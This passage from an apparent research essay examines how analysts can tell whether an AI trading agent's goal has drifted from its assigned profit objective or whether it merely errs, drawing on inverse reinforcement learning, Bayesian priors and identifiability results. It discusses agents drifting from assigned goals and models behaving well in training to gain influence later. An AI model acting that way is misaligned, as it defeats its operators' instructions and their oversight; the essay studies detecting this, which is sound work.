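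weight of g = P(g) × P(actions so far | g) / Q(g)

Here P(g) is the word's prior probability and Q(g) is the probability that the algorithm would propose the word at that point. Dividing by Q(g) cancels the advantage the word gained because the behaviour suggested it. The algorithm also tests each new word against all the earlier actions. When someone stacks "i" on "nk", "pink" is an obvious proposal, but it loses nearly all its weight once they put "t" on the "p" block.

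An analyst usually can't say how likely they were to think of low emissions as a goal after seeing the purchases. They can get much the same protection by listing possible goals, with a probability for each, before looking at the record.

### Where the list of goals comes from

The number 50 was arbitrary. For a real agent, the list of candidate goals depends on where the analyst looks for them, and each source biases the comparison.

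The simplest way to choose candidate goals is to take them from the environment. In their first two experiments, Baker and colleagues limited the final goals to the three destinations marked on the screen. With so few candidates, each gets a large share of the prior, so a few purposeful steps towards one are convincing evidence for it. A goal that isn't among the candidates has a prior of zero, and no evidence can raise its probability. The agent that always bought local companies looked error-prone because its goal was not among the candidates.

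Limiting the candidate goals to the assigned goal and its plausible misreadings favours the error hypothesis, because a misreading can explain lasting deviations by an agent that is still trying to pursue the assigned goal. In one experiment by Menon and colleagues, several models with the goal of profit took over a portfolio of low-emission stocks. They put each quarter's new money into profitable stocks but didn't sell the low-emission ones. An agent that thought its instructions applied only to new money would do the same. Menon and colleagues count this as drift, since the prompt explicitly required the agent to use the total budget. In a related test, though, GPT-5-mini followed the goal consistently only when the prompt spelled out that requirement. Menon and colleagues add that a model might be unsure what a vague prompt means, or might settle on the reading that suits preferences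 it already has. If the second is possible, part of the prior probability assigned to misreadings belongs to the hypothesis that the model has a different goal.

A goal that appears in the agent's context raises the prior probability of drift, particularly towards that goal. In the trading simulation, all the outside pressure is towards lower emissions, so an analyst can justify giving that goal most of the drift prior before looking at the agent's purchases. When Menon and colleagues replaced the profit goal in the system prompt with the emissions goal partway through a run, the agents almost always pursued one goal or the other completely, and very rarely a mixture. This supports listing only those two goals as candidates in this simulation, though it offers little else to pursue. In other settings, a list taken from the context would leave out any goals the agent acquired in training.

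*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay from 2025, argues that training strengthens whatever patterns in a model lead to rewarded behaviour, so motivations that reliably lead to such behaviour should have a high probability. It describes three kinds. A model might seek reward or something closely tied to it, seek some long-term outcome and behave well in training to gain influence later, or have a patchwork of narrower motivations that together lead to high reward. Other influences also affect these probabilities, such as habits learned from human text and how salient the developers made the goals they intended. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* has a similar list for an imagined future system and includes goals that are useful for many purposes, such as knowledge, power and resources.

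A goal from training exists before the run begins and can show up without any change inside the agent, so an analyst who considers such goals likely has no reason to raise γ. According to the essay, some motivations are active only in certain contexts, so moving from one context to another during a run could look exactly like a change of goal. The follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, acknowledges that the model leaves out how reflection and deliberation affect an AI's motivations. This omission is serious for long runs, since reflection is one way a goal could really change partway through.

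The essay also mentions a counting argument that a model is more likely to have a long-term goal than a reward-like one because there are vastly more long-term goals. The argument relies on spreading the prior evenly over individual goals. With one reward-like goal and 49 long-term ones, an even spread gives the long-term goals 98% together. Dividing the prior equally between the two kinds of goal first gives the long-term goals 50%. Either way, no single long-term goal gets more than 2%, so the argument gives little support to any particular one.

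### Priors over reward weights

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, do without a list of goals. They infer the objective that a language model acquired in training by comparing its text with text from an earlier version of the model. In their main experiments, the training had made the model less toxic. The reward for a text is a weighted sum of numerical features that describe it, and the unknown goal is the set of weights θ. Their prior is a zero-mean Gaussian:

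θ ~ N(0, σ₀² I)

Each weight has an independent normal prior centred on zero, with the same width σ₀ for every weight. Bou and colleagues describe this as an initial belief that no feature is more important than any other.

Under this zero-mean prior, any goal is as probable as its opposite. That is reasonable for an audit that starts with no information about the agent's goal, but an agent with a system prompt has been told what to pursue. If an analyst uses the prior for such an agent, the assigned goal gets no extra probability, which favours the drift hypothesis. Centring the bell curves on the weights of the assigned goal would fix this. The narrower the curves, the more the prior would favour goals close to the assigned one over unrelated goals.

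The width of the prior on the weights also affects how error-prone the agent is assumed to be. Bou and colleagues fix the parameter that plays the role of β, but larger weights have the same effect as a larger β. A very wide prior therefore amounts to assuming that the agent hardly ever makes mistakes, the same assumption that raised the Bayes factor from 277 to 13,700.

The shape of the prior also favours some goals over others. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, suggest a uniform prior for an analyst with no information, and a Gaussian or Laplacian prior when most states have negligible rewards. For planning problems, in which a few states are valuable and most are not, they suggest a Beta distribution with peaks at both ends of the range. The choice between Gaussian and Laplacian matters when, for example, one goal puts a weight of 4 on a single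 feature and another puts a weight of 1 on each of four features. With a width of 1, the Gaussian makes the second goal about 400 times as probable as the first, while the Laplacian makes them equally probable. The Gaussian is therefore a poor choice if the worry is that an agent will become fixated on one thing.

Bou and colleagues split their data into five rounds and use each round's posterior as the prior for the next. The posterior narrowed steadily over the rounds. This procedure assumes that the objective stays the same, as it did in their experiments. For an agent whose goal may change, the analyst should widen the prior a little between rounds, for the same reason that M2 allows for a switch before each action. Bou and colleagues treat any widening of the posterior as a warning that the data conflict or that the model is wrong, and a change of goal could cause such a conflict.

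### Base rates from earlier runs

Test runs of the same agent are the most direct evidence for how often its goal changes, but a few runs without a change leave that rate very uncertain. Menon and colleagues used ten runs per experiment in the trading simulation and five in an emergency-room triage simulation. If an agent kept its goal in all ten runs, the true rate of change could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below 1% at the same confidence level, an analyst would need about 300 runs, all without a change.

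A few short clean runs also don't rule out goal change in longer runs. Ten clean runs of 30 steps each are compatible, at the same confidence level, with a γ of 0.01, and an agent with that γ would almost certainly change goals during a run of 1,000 steps.

Drift rates also transfer poorly between settings. Menon and colleagues found that models with almost no drift in the original simulation often drifted after taking over from a weaker agent that had already drifted, and that results in the emergency-room setting differed from those in the original simulation. How well a model obeyed its system prompt over a conflicting user message didn't reliably predict its resistance to drift. A base rate is most trustworthy when the model, the prompt, the length of the run, the pressure on the agent and the source of its history all match the case being judged.

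When the new run might not match the test conditions, a small chance of a mismatch can dominate the prior for drift. Suppose the rate of goal change is 0.5% in conditions like the tests and 50% when the agent inherits a bad history, and the analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that the new run has inherited one. The prior for drift is then 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 5.5%, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a bad history.

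Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had a mild form of the same problem. When they used raw word frequencies from everyday text as the prior for their block-stacking task, the model matched people's guesses poorly. It matched them much better when they flattened the prior by shrinking the differences between common and rare words. Flattening is a sensible precaution for any base rate taken from another setting.

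An analyst can make two mistakes even with a well-matched base rate. A drift score includes deviations from any cause, so an analyst who uses it as the rate of goal change assumes in advance that none of those deviations were errors. An analyst also counts evidence twice if they raise the prior because a monitor flagged the run for low-emission purchases and then include the same purchases in the Bayes factor.

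### Finding the prior that flips the verdict

Reporting the prior probability of drift at which drift and error become equally probable, 1 / (1 + Bayes factor), is more useful than choosing a prior of exactly 1%, which no analyst can defend. Readers can then judge whether their own prior is higher or lower. The table gives this prior for the record with four profitable purchases out of 20. The rows for 50 goals assume that low emissions is the only goal that fits the record.

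| Assumptions | Factor for drift | Drift if the prior is 1% | Drift if the prior is 10% | Prior at which the verdict flips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New goal known in advance, random error only | 277 | 74% | 97% | 0.36% |
| The same, with a very wide range for β under error | 13,700 | 99% | Over 99.9% | 0.007% |
| New goal known in advance, 5% chance of misreading profit as low emissions | 19 | 16% | 68% | 5% |
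| 50 possible new goals, random error only | 5.5 | 5% | 38% | 15% |
| 50 possible new goals, 5% chance of misreading profit as low emissions | 0.37 | 0.4% | 4% | 73% |
| 50 possible new goals, 5% chance shared among 50 possible misreadings | 4.5 | 4% | 33% | 18% |

The prior at which the conclusion flips ranges from less than 0.01% to 73%, although the agent's 20 choices are the same in every row. An analyst who considers priors from 0.1% to 10% plausible can't tell from this record whether the agent's goal drifted or the agent pursued its original goal noisily.

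The last two rows differ only in whether the analyst treats the two hypotheses alike. The comparison favours the error hypothesis if the analyst divides the drift prior among 50 goals but gives the whole 5% to the one misreading that fits the record. Unequal treatment is sometimes justified. If the profit and emissions columns sit side by side under similar headings, most of the 5% should go to that misreading. Most of the drift prior should go to low emissions if the agent has just received ten emails about climate change.

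When the record gives stronger evidence, the conclusion holds under more of these changes to the prior. For ten profitable purchases followed by ten low-emission ones, the Bayes factor in favor of drift was about 7,800, so drift is the more probable explanation if its prior is above 0.013%. Splitting the drift prior among 50 goals raises this threshold to 0.6%, which is still below the analyst's initial prior of 1%.

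Even odds may also be the wrong threshold for acting. With a factor of 277, an owner who would pause the agent at a 10% chance of drift should pause it if their prior for drift is above 0.04%. An owner who would retrain it only at a 90% chance should retrain it if their prior is above 3%.

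## Different goals that predict the same behaviour

Two goals can predict exactly the same actions, and then no record of the agent's actions, however long, can distinguish them. This can happen even when the analyst knows what kind of mistakes the agent makes and how its actions affect the world, which we assume for now.

When Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000, they observed that infinitely many reward functions can explain the policy of an agent that makes no mistakes. A reward function explains such a policy if, in every state, the action the agent takes is worth at least as much as any alternative. The woman who always steps right may care only about reaching the station, or she may also get a little pleasure from passing a kiosk on square 4. She may even be indifferent to everything, since an agent with the same reward everywhere loses nothing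 by stepping right.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates two sources of this ambiguity. Representational ambiguity mostly concerns how the analyst writes a goal down. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states describe the same goal as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because adding a constant to every reward or multiplying them all by a positive constant doesn't change what the agent does. Experimental ambiguity arises when two different goals lead to the same behaviour in the environment the analyst happened to observe.

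An example of experimental ambiguity is an agent in a walled grid that always takes a shortest path to square x. It may want only x, or it may also want square y a little and pass through y whenever that adds no steps. Its behaviour in this one grid fits both explanations. When the walls change, the agent's route shows that it also wants y, and in another grid it goes to y if x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four steps away. A trading agent could similarly have a slight preference for low emissions, which would affect its purchases only when two stocks were equally profitable.

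### The scale of the reward

Scaling the rewards has the same effect on a Boltzmann agent as scaling β, so a careful agent with little at stake looks the same as a careless agent with a lot at stake. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) analyses this problem in zero-sum games where both players choose noisily. Behaviour depends only on the product of β and the rewards, so even unlimited data can't determine the two separately.

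Their remedy is to fix the overall size of the rewards in advance. The same algebra works for a single trading agent whose reward is a weighted sum of profit and emissions saved. An analyst can infer β times each weight from the agent's choices. If these products are 3 for profit and 4 for emissions, and the analyst requires the squares of the weights to add up to 1, then β must be 5 and the weights 0.6 and 0.8. An analyst who assumed weights ten times as large would get a β of 0.5 and weights of 6 and 8, still in the ratio 3 to 4. Virk and colleagues confirmed this in simulated games, where the estimated direction of the weights stayed accurate even when the assumed size was wrong by a factor of ten.

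They prove that fixing the size gives a unique answer if and only if two further conditions hold:

- The observed choices must vary the features independently (the rank condition). If every tonne of emissions saved costs exactly $50 in profit, a preference for low-emission stocks shows only that a tonne is worth more than $50 to the agent. It may still care about profit, or it may have stopped caring about it.
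- The behaviour must not be uniformly random (the non-uniformity condition), because random choices don't point towards any goal.

The scale problem also affects what counts as an error. If a trading agent starts making more mistakes, it may have become careless, or it may care less about profit. These two explanations predict the same behaviour unless the agent also cares about something else, such as saving effort.

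Suppose an hour of research would add $700 to expected profit, and β times the weight is 4 per $1,000 of profit and 2 per hour of effort saved. The agent does the research 69% of the time. This falls to 60% if β halves, and to 35% if only the weight on profit halves instead. No positive β could produce 35% with the original weights.

### Potential shaping

Rewards can also change in a way that looks like a new goal but has no effect on behaviour. Ng, Harada and Russell described this technique, called potential shaping, in 1999. It gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adjusts the reward for moving from s to the next state s′:

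R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + discount factor × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor is how much a reward one step later counts compared with the same reward now. Suppose it is 1, so delay doesn't matter, and the woman on square 3 is heading for the station on square 5. Each step originally has a reward of −1. If we give square 4 a potential of 5 and every other square 0, the reward becomes 4 for stepping onto square 4 and −6 for stepping off it.

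| Route from square 3 | Original rewards | Shaped rewards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To 4, then 5 | −1 − 1 = −2 | 4 − 6 = −2 |
| To 2, back to 3, then 4 and 5 | −1 − 1 − 1 − 1 = −4 | −1 − 1 + 4 − 6 = −4 |

An equal penalty for leaving square 4 cancels the bonus for arriving there, so every route to the station keeps its original total reward. With β = 1, the woman steps right from square 3 with probability 0.88 under either reward function. But anyone who read the shaped rewards literally would think she loved reaching square 4 and hated leaving it.

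The two reward functions can predict different behaviour when the environment changes. Many methods assign a reward to each state and action, regardless of where the action leads. In the shaped version, "step right on square 3" would then earn 4. If roadworks block that step, the model predicts that she will walk into the barrier repeatedly, earning 4 each time. Under the original rewards, she would look for a way round. Rawat and Rust (2026) describe this as a general problem in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey covering both economics and machine learning. Reward functions that fit the same behaviour can make different predictions once actions have different consequences.

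### A reward function that fits anything

Rawat and Rust also give an estimator that fits any policy perfectly and requires no knowledge of the agent's aims. With β = 1, it sets the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it:

r(s, a) = log π(a | s)

If the woman steps right from square 3 88% of the time, stepping right gets a reward of −0.13 and stepping left gets −2.12. The exponentials of these rewards are 0.88 and 0.12, so the fit is exact. It would be just as exact for a drifted agent, a clumsy one or a series of coin tosses. The estimator is a special case of potential shaping in which the potential of each state is its value to the agent, so the reward for the current action includes everything the agent expects from the future. The woman then appears to like stepping right for its own sake, and the model predicts that she will keep doing so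 even if the station moves to square 1.

So a perfect fit is not evidence that the analyst has found the agent's goal, just as it was not evidence for the goal of buying exactly the 20 stocks that the trading agent bought.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe every reward function that fits a given policy. They use a close relative of the Boltzmann rule, in which the agent also gets a bonus for keeping its choices varied. For any function v that assigns a value to each state, they prove that exactly one reward function produces both the observed policy and those values:

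r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − discount factor × expected v(next state)

Setting v to zero everywhere gives the trivial estimator. Since v can be anything, the policy leaves one number per state undetermined. With 100 states and five actions in each, the reward function has 500 entries. The fifth probability in each state follows from the other four, so the policy determines 400 numbers and leaves 100 free.

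### What a Boltzmann policy does determine

If the reward can also depend on where an action leads, there is a further ambiguity, because reward can be moved between the action's possible outcomes without changing the action's expected reward. Skalse and Abate (2024) call this S′-redistribution in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

Suppose two trading agents place orders that go through half the time. The first gets a reward of 10 only when an order goes through, and the second gets 10 only when it fails. Placing an order has an expected reward of 5 for both, so they behave identically despite having opposite goals. If a faster exchange raises the success rate to 90%, the expected reward becomes 9 for the first agent and 1 for the second. If doing nothing is worth 4, the first agent will usually place the order and the second usually won't.

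S′-redistribution can also change the reward for an impossible outcome by any amount. If an agent never has the opportunity to falsify an emissions report, an observer cannot tell from its purchases whether it would want to.

Skalse and Abate show that a Boltzmann policy determines the reward function up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution if the analyst knows β, the discount factor and the dynamics. Their earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), proved that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by shaping, redistribution and positive rescaling. A Boltzmann policy therefore reveals how the agent would rank every policy available in that environment, including those it never follows.

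An agent's mistakes help the analyst identify its goal, given enough data and a known form of error. If a perfect agent always buys the best of three stocks, its choices don't show which of the other two it prefers. A Boltzmann agent sometimes buys the other two as well, and how often it buys each shows which it prefers.

### Using a second environment

The analyst can separate immediate rewards from future ones by observing how the same goal is pursued under different conditions. Cao and colleagues prove that two policies for the same reward function determine it up to an additive constant if the discount factors or the dynamics differ sufficiently. The difference is sufficient when adding a constant is the only change to the rewards that would leave both policies the same.

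Suppose a trading agent can buy a research report that pays off next quarter. With β = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, it buys the report 85% of the time, which implies that buying is worth 1.7 more than not buying. The agent may get an immediate reward of 1.7 for buying the report. Or it may get a reward of −0.1 now and 2 when the report pays off next quarter, since −0.1 + 0.9 × 2 is also 1.7. If the discount factor were 0.5, an agent with the immediate reward would still buy 85% of the time, while one with the later reward would buy 71% of the time.

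The contrast has to be large enough to measure. With discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, the two explanations' predictions would differ by only about a quarter of a percentage point in the second environment. Cao and colleagues warn that small errors in the estimated policies can spoil the result when the environments are too similar.

The theorem also allows for the possibility that no reward function fits both policies. Suppose an analyst compares an agent's behaviour before and after its environment changes, with 100 states and five actions. A common reward function has to satisfy 500 equations with only 200 unknowns, so two arbitrary policies would almost never have one. If the analyst can't find one, the goal has changed or some other assumption is wrong, such as the value of β or the form of the errors. With real data, sampling error would also prevent an exact fit, so the analyst would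 need to check whether the misfit is larger than chance would produce.

Other methods add an assumption instead of an environment. Economists often choose one "anchor" action in each state and assume that they know its reward, which supplies the one missing number per state. For a trading agent, they might set the reward for doing nothing to zero. Rawat and Rust warn that this assumption can cause serious errors. If the agent does value doing nothing, perhaps because it saves effort, the estimated rewards will be wrong even though they fit the behaviour perfectly.

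Another option is to assume that the agent cares only about states, not the actions that lead to them. This rules out a preference for stepping right. Fu and colleagues proved in 2018 that, if the dynamics are also deterministic, a method that separates the reward from the shaping terms can recover the reward up to a constant. According to Rawat and Rust, Fu and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated four-legged ant with two of its legs disabled. An ant trained on the separated reward learned to crawl, while one trained with a method that doesn't separate the reward from the shaping terms failed completely. The states-only assumption suits an agent whose task is to produce an outcome, such as profit, but fits poorly if the agent's instructions also restrict how it may do so.

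### Which wrong assumptions do harm

The analyst will usually have some of these details wrong. Skalse and Abate ask when the inferred goal is still right, assuming unlimited data and allowing any reward function.

| Mistaken assumption | What is still guaranteed about the inferred goal |
| --- | --- |
| Wrong β in the Boltzmann rule | The agent's ranking of all policies |
| Boltzmann rule, when the agent errs in another way but takes the best actions most often | Which policies are best, but not how the others rank |
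| Boltzmann rule, when the best actions are not the most common | Neither |
| Perfect optimality, when the agent makes mistakes | Neither |
| Wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics | Neither |

A wrong β is harmless only if the analyst lets the scale of the rewards vary, so that the inferred rewards can grow or shrink to compensate. When the analyst compares two goals with fixed rewards on a short record, β affects how strong the evidence is.

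The second row covers lapses. An agent that chooses at random 10% of the time and otherwise follows the Boltzmann rule still takes its best action most often, so the analyst can identify its best policies even if the model leaves out lapses. The guarantee fails for the commuter who habitually takes the slower route and for the short-sighted agent that spends its only key on the wrong door, because the action each takes most often isn't the best one for its real goal.

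If an analyst assumes that an agent pursues its goal perfectly, a single mistake by the agent can lead the analyst to infer the wrong goal. Suppose a trading agent buys the most profitable stock 19 times and a less profitable one once. Under this assumption, the agent can't be maximizing profit, so the analyst has to infer some other goal that makes all 20 purchases optimal.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that, however small a mistake in the discount factor or the dynamics is, some inferred reward functions are about 0.5 or more from the true one. The scale runs from 0 to 1, and 0.5 means that the two reward functions are nearly unrelated. For the discount factor, the only exceptions are environments in which the agent's actions don't affect what happens next. In 2023, Skalse and Abate had expected a nearly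 correct discount factor to lead to a roughly correct ranking of policies.

With potential shaping, a small error in the discount factor can have a large effect. Suppose one state has a potential of 1,000, all others have zero, and the shaping terms are calculated with a discount factor of 0.99. If the agent's discount factor is also 0.99, the terms cancel and have no effect on its behaviour. If it were 0.98, they would leave an extra reward of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 for each arrival in that state. This would amount to a different goal if nothing else the agent can do earns more than 1.

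This worst case requires huge rewards and penalties that almost exactly offset each other, and few analysts would give such a goal much prior probability. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the set of possible reward functions may avoid the problem, as long as the true one remains in the set. A slightly wrong discount factor is unlikely to matter to an analyst comparing profit with low emissions as possible goals. It is more dangerous for someone who infers a whole table of rewards from behaviour and then reads the numbers as the agent's desires.

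They also prove that small errors in the estimated policy can lead to large errors in the inferred goal, for any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward. For example, one agent might buy the more profitable of two stocks 51% of the time and another 49% of the time. Their preferences are opposite, but an analyst would need to see about 3,700 of an agent's choices to expect odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the correct preference.

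### Which ambiguities hide drift

If an analyst estimates an agent's rewards separately for the first and second halves of a run, the two estimates may look very different even though the goal is the same. Rescaling rewards by a positive constant doesn't change what the agent wants, and shaping and redistribution don't change how it ranks the available policies in that environment. The size of the difference between the estimates is therefore a poor measure of drift, and it is safer to compare how they rank those policies. For example, weights of 1 on profit and −1 on emissions describe the same goal as weights of 100 and −100, although the numbers are far apart. Weights of 0.01 and −0.01 are numerically very close to −0.01 and 0.01, which describe the opposite goal.

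An observer can't detect drift from behaviour when the old and new goals favour the same action in every situation the agent meets. Suppose that for 60 steps the lowest-emission stock is also the most profitable. An agent that switches from profit to low emissions at step 10 keeps buying the same stock. Each purchase has the same probability under both goals, so the Bayes factor stays at 1.

Suppose that prices change after step 60, and the agent buys the low-emission stock for the next 20 steps although that stock earns less. As with the agent that read reports before it started buying, the goal may have changed well before the first visible deviation. But this agent may have wanted low emissions from the start, and the two explanations can be separated only by their priors. If the switching probability γ is 0.001, there is about a 6% chance that an agent with the assigned goal switched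 to low emissions during the first 60 steps. If the analyst also started with a 2% probability that the agent had wanted low emissions all along, the odds are nearly three to one that its goal changed during the run. Further purchases in the same market don't change those odds.

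## Why goals and rationality cannot both be inferred from behaviour alone

So far the analyst has had some idea of how the agent makes mistakes. When the planner is known, behaviour determines the reward function up to potential shaping, according to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026). Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone reveals nothing about the goal if the planner is unknown, and they argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem.

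### Every goal fits every policy

Armstrong and Mindermann give their observer more than any real analyst could have. The observer knows the environment and the agent's whole policy, and so knows what the agent would do in every situation. The task is to split the policy π into a planner p and a reward function R such that p(R) = π. Any pair that satisfies this equation is compatible with the policy. Theorem 1 in their paper says:

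For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

The proof takes one line. Let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives.

Suppose a trading agent buys the most profitable stock every quarter for ten years. It may want profit and be good at pursuing it. Or it may want to go bankrupt but have a planner that buys the most profitable stock whatever the agent wants. The second explanation is absurd, but the purchases are consistent with both.

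Watching the agent in more environments doesn't reveal its goal without an assumption about how it plans. When Amin and Singh moved the walls of their grid, they could infer from the agent's new route that it also wanted square y, but only because they assumed that it always took the best route. Without that assumption, an agent that wants only square x could have a planner that sends it to y whenever the walls are in the new position. The observer in Theorem 1 already knows the agent's full policy, which covers every arrangement of the walls, so a new environment adds no information.

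In Bayesian terms, the probability of a policy given a goal is a sum over planners:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p)

The observer can't calculate this sum without P(p), a prior over planners. Behaviour can update that prior but can't supply it.

For the trading agent that made four profitable purchases out of 20, the Bayes factor depends heavily on this prior. The factor of 277 for drift came from assuming that an agent serves its own goal at least half the time. If every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally probable under both hypotheses, the factor is exactly 1 whatever the agent buys. If the analyst allows a 5% chance, under either hypothesis, that the agent reliably works against its own goal, the factor is 18, and no number of further purchases could raise it above 19. The possibility of a one-off misreading limits the factor in a similar way.

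Acting on a guess about the goal is also risky. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for agents with a corrupted reward signal. The theorem concerns regret, the reward an agent loses by not following the best policy. For any policy chosen without knowing the reward function, there is some reward function for which the regret is at least half of the largest possible. One NeurIPS reviewer saw little novelty in this part of the paper and considered the simplicity argument the main contribution.

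### Why simple explanations include absurd ones

Theorems of this kind usually no longer apply once simpler explanations have a higher prior probability. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of it. In the corresponding prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so ten more bits make it about a thousand times less probable.

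One might expect this prior to rule out a planner that ignores its goal. It doesn't, because several absurd pairs are very short to write for anyone who already has the policy:

- **Indifferent planner, zero reward.** The agent wants nothing and just follows π.
- **Greedy planner, reward for following the policy.** The reward is 1 for the action that π prescribes and 0 for any other, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The agent likes doing whatever it does.
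- **The greedy pair with both signs reversed.** The action that π prescribes has a reward of −1, and the planner always takes the action with the lowest reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs degenerate. The greedy pair resembles Rawat and Rust's reward function that fits any policy.

Negating both the planner and the reward function in a sensible explanation also gives another explanation that fits the same policy. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that responds to each reward function as p would respond to its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. For example, if a competent agent that wants profit fits the policy, so does an agent that wants losses and is as bad at causing them as the first is good at making money.

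The argument that simplicity fails to exclude these pairs has four steps:

1. Take the shortest program for any compatible pair. A short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function", turns it into a program for the policy. So the policy is at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair.
2. Other short instructions turn the policy into each degenerate pair, for example by attaching a reward of zero.
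3. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest compatible pair.
4. Reversing both signs also takes only a short instruction, so (−p, −R) is about as complex as (p, R).

The length of a pair's description depends on the programming language. Anyone could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for their favourite pair and every other pair takes a million symbols. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring a language to be c-reasonable, which means that the operations that build these pairs never add more than c bits. They expect c to be small in ordinary languages, where the operations need little more than a loop over the actions or a minus sign. But there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, and if c were 20, a pair that counts as "slightly" more complex could be a million times less probable.

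Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, in a c-reasonable language, the degenerate pairs are at most c bits more complex than the simplest compatible pair, and that (p, R) and (−p, −R) differ in complexity by at most c bits. They only conjecture that the correct pair, meaning the one that people would judge reasonable, is more complex than the degenerate ones, and they give three arguments for this.

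One argument is that the correct pair of planner and goal has to contain a lot of detail about biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of the planner would have to give the size of this effect for each person and explain why it was stronger for chocolate than for wine. Another argument is that judgements about what is rational vary between cultures, between individuals and even with the order of the questions, so any particular split between planner and goal includes choices that the policy doesn't settle. Finally, people have long looked for a simple rule that derives preferences from behaviour, and nobody has found one.

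A proof in the version submitted to NeurIPS assumed that information about biases is complex even for someone who has the policy. The same reviewer called this a strong assumption that the paper hadn't justified, and asked for an upper bound on the constant. The authors' reply persuaded the reviewer that the assumption was plausible, but the later version still calls the claim a conjecture.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't penalise the indifferent planner, which runs as fast as the policy. The greedy planner is slower because it has to run the policy once for each available action, but a planner that can read the reward function's code can avoid this repetition. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but not mixtures of them, such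 as a planner that is indifferent in some situations and greedy in the rest.

### Several short descriptions of one record

Suppose a trading agent's policy is to buy the more profitable of two stocks for ten steps, then the one that saves more emissions for another ten. At each step it reads a table with eight columns of data, including profit and emissions saved. Let L be the length of the drift explanation.

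| Explanation | Reward function | Planner | Description length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drift | Profit for ten steps, then emissions saved | Buys the stock with the higher reward | L |
| Misreading | Profit throughout | Buys the stock with the higher reward for ten steps, then reads the emissions column as profit | L, give or take a few bits |
| Drift with both signs reversed | Losses for ten steps, then extra emissions | Buys the stock with the lower reward | L, give or take a few bits |
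| No goal | Zero | Follows the policy | L, give or take a few bits |
| Random error | Profit throughout | Buys the stock with the higher reward for ten steps, then tosses a coin | About L + 7 bits, plus one bit for every further purchase |

The drift explanation must include two of the eight columns, at three bits each, one of 20 possible dates, at just over four bits, and an instruction to compare the stocks. The misreading explanation has the same parts, but the change of column is in the planner instead of the reward function. The random error explanation leaves out the emissions column, which saves three bits, but it needs ten more bits to specify the results of the ten coin tosses.

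A preference for simpler explanations can distinguish drift from random error if the record is long enough, but it can't distinguish drift from a lasting misreading. If one of those two explanations were three bits shorter to describe, it would be eight times as probable as the other, but that ratio would reflect the description language rather than the agent, because a different language could reverse the gap.

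Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a case with the same structure, in which someone manipulates a person, for example through advertising or, in the extreme, brain surgery. During the manipulation, the person acts to maximise some other reward function. This behaviour is compatible with a rational planner and a reward function that changes when the manipulation starts. It is also compatible with the original reward function and a planner that stops serving it at that moment. Armstrong and Mindermann use the second interpretation to define overriding someone's preferences as putting them in a situation where their behaviour leads to high regret by their original reward function. The definition is useful only to someone who already knows that function. If an agent starts buying low-emission stocks after a series of emails from stakeholders, the emails may have given it a new goal or disrupted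 its pursuit of the old one.

### Does the argument prove too much?

Physicists make a similar split when they explain a sequence of events by laws acting on initial conditions. This split also allows degenerate pairs, such as an empty void as the initial conditions and a single law that precisely these events occur. Hardly anyone concludes from this that Occam's razor is useless in physics, so perhaps the argument about goals proves too much.

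The correct pair may still be shorter than every degenerate pair. Each degenerate pair contains the policy, which a program has to generate, and the shortest way to generate it may be to apply the correct planner to the correct reward function. Each degenerate pair would then contain the correct pair and be slightly longer, so a search for the shortest program would find the correct pair first. The arguments for the conjecture don't rule this out, because the correct pair could be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate an equally complex policy. The long failure to find a simple rule is also weak evidence that none exists, since physicists haven't found a complete theory yet either, and that theory may be simple.

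A defender of the conjecture can answer that the correct pair determines both the policy and how far the agent falls short of its goal in each situation. If no short program can calculate these shortfalls from the policy, a program that generates both must be longer than one that generates the policy alone. However, this answer assumes that no such short program exists, which is the point in dispute.

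The two splits also serve different purposes. A physicist who could predict the result of every possible experiment would have little left to find out, but predicting every purchase by the trading agent wouldn't tell an analyst whether it had drifted, because prediction doesn't require a split into goal and planner. The split matters for counterfactual questions about the agent, such as what a more careful agent with the same goal would have bought after step ten. Under the drift explanation it would have bought low-emission stocks, and under the misreading explanation it would have bought profitable ones.

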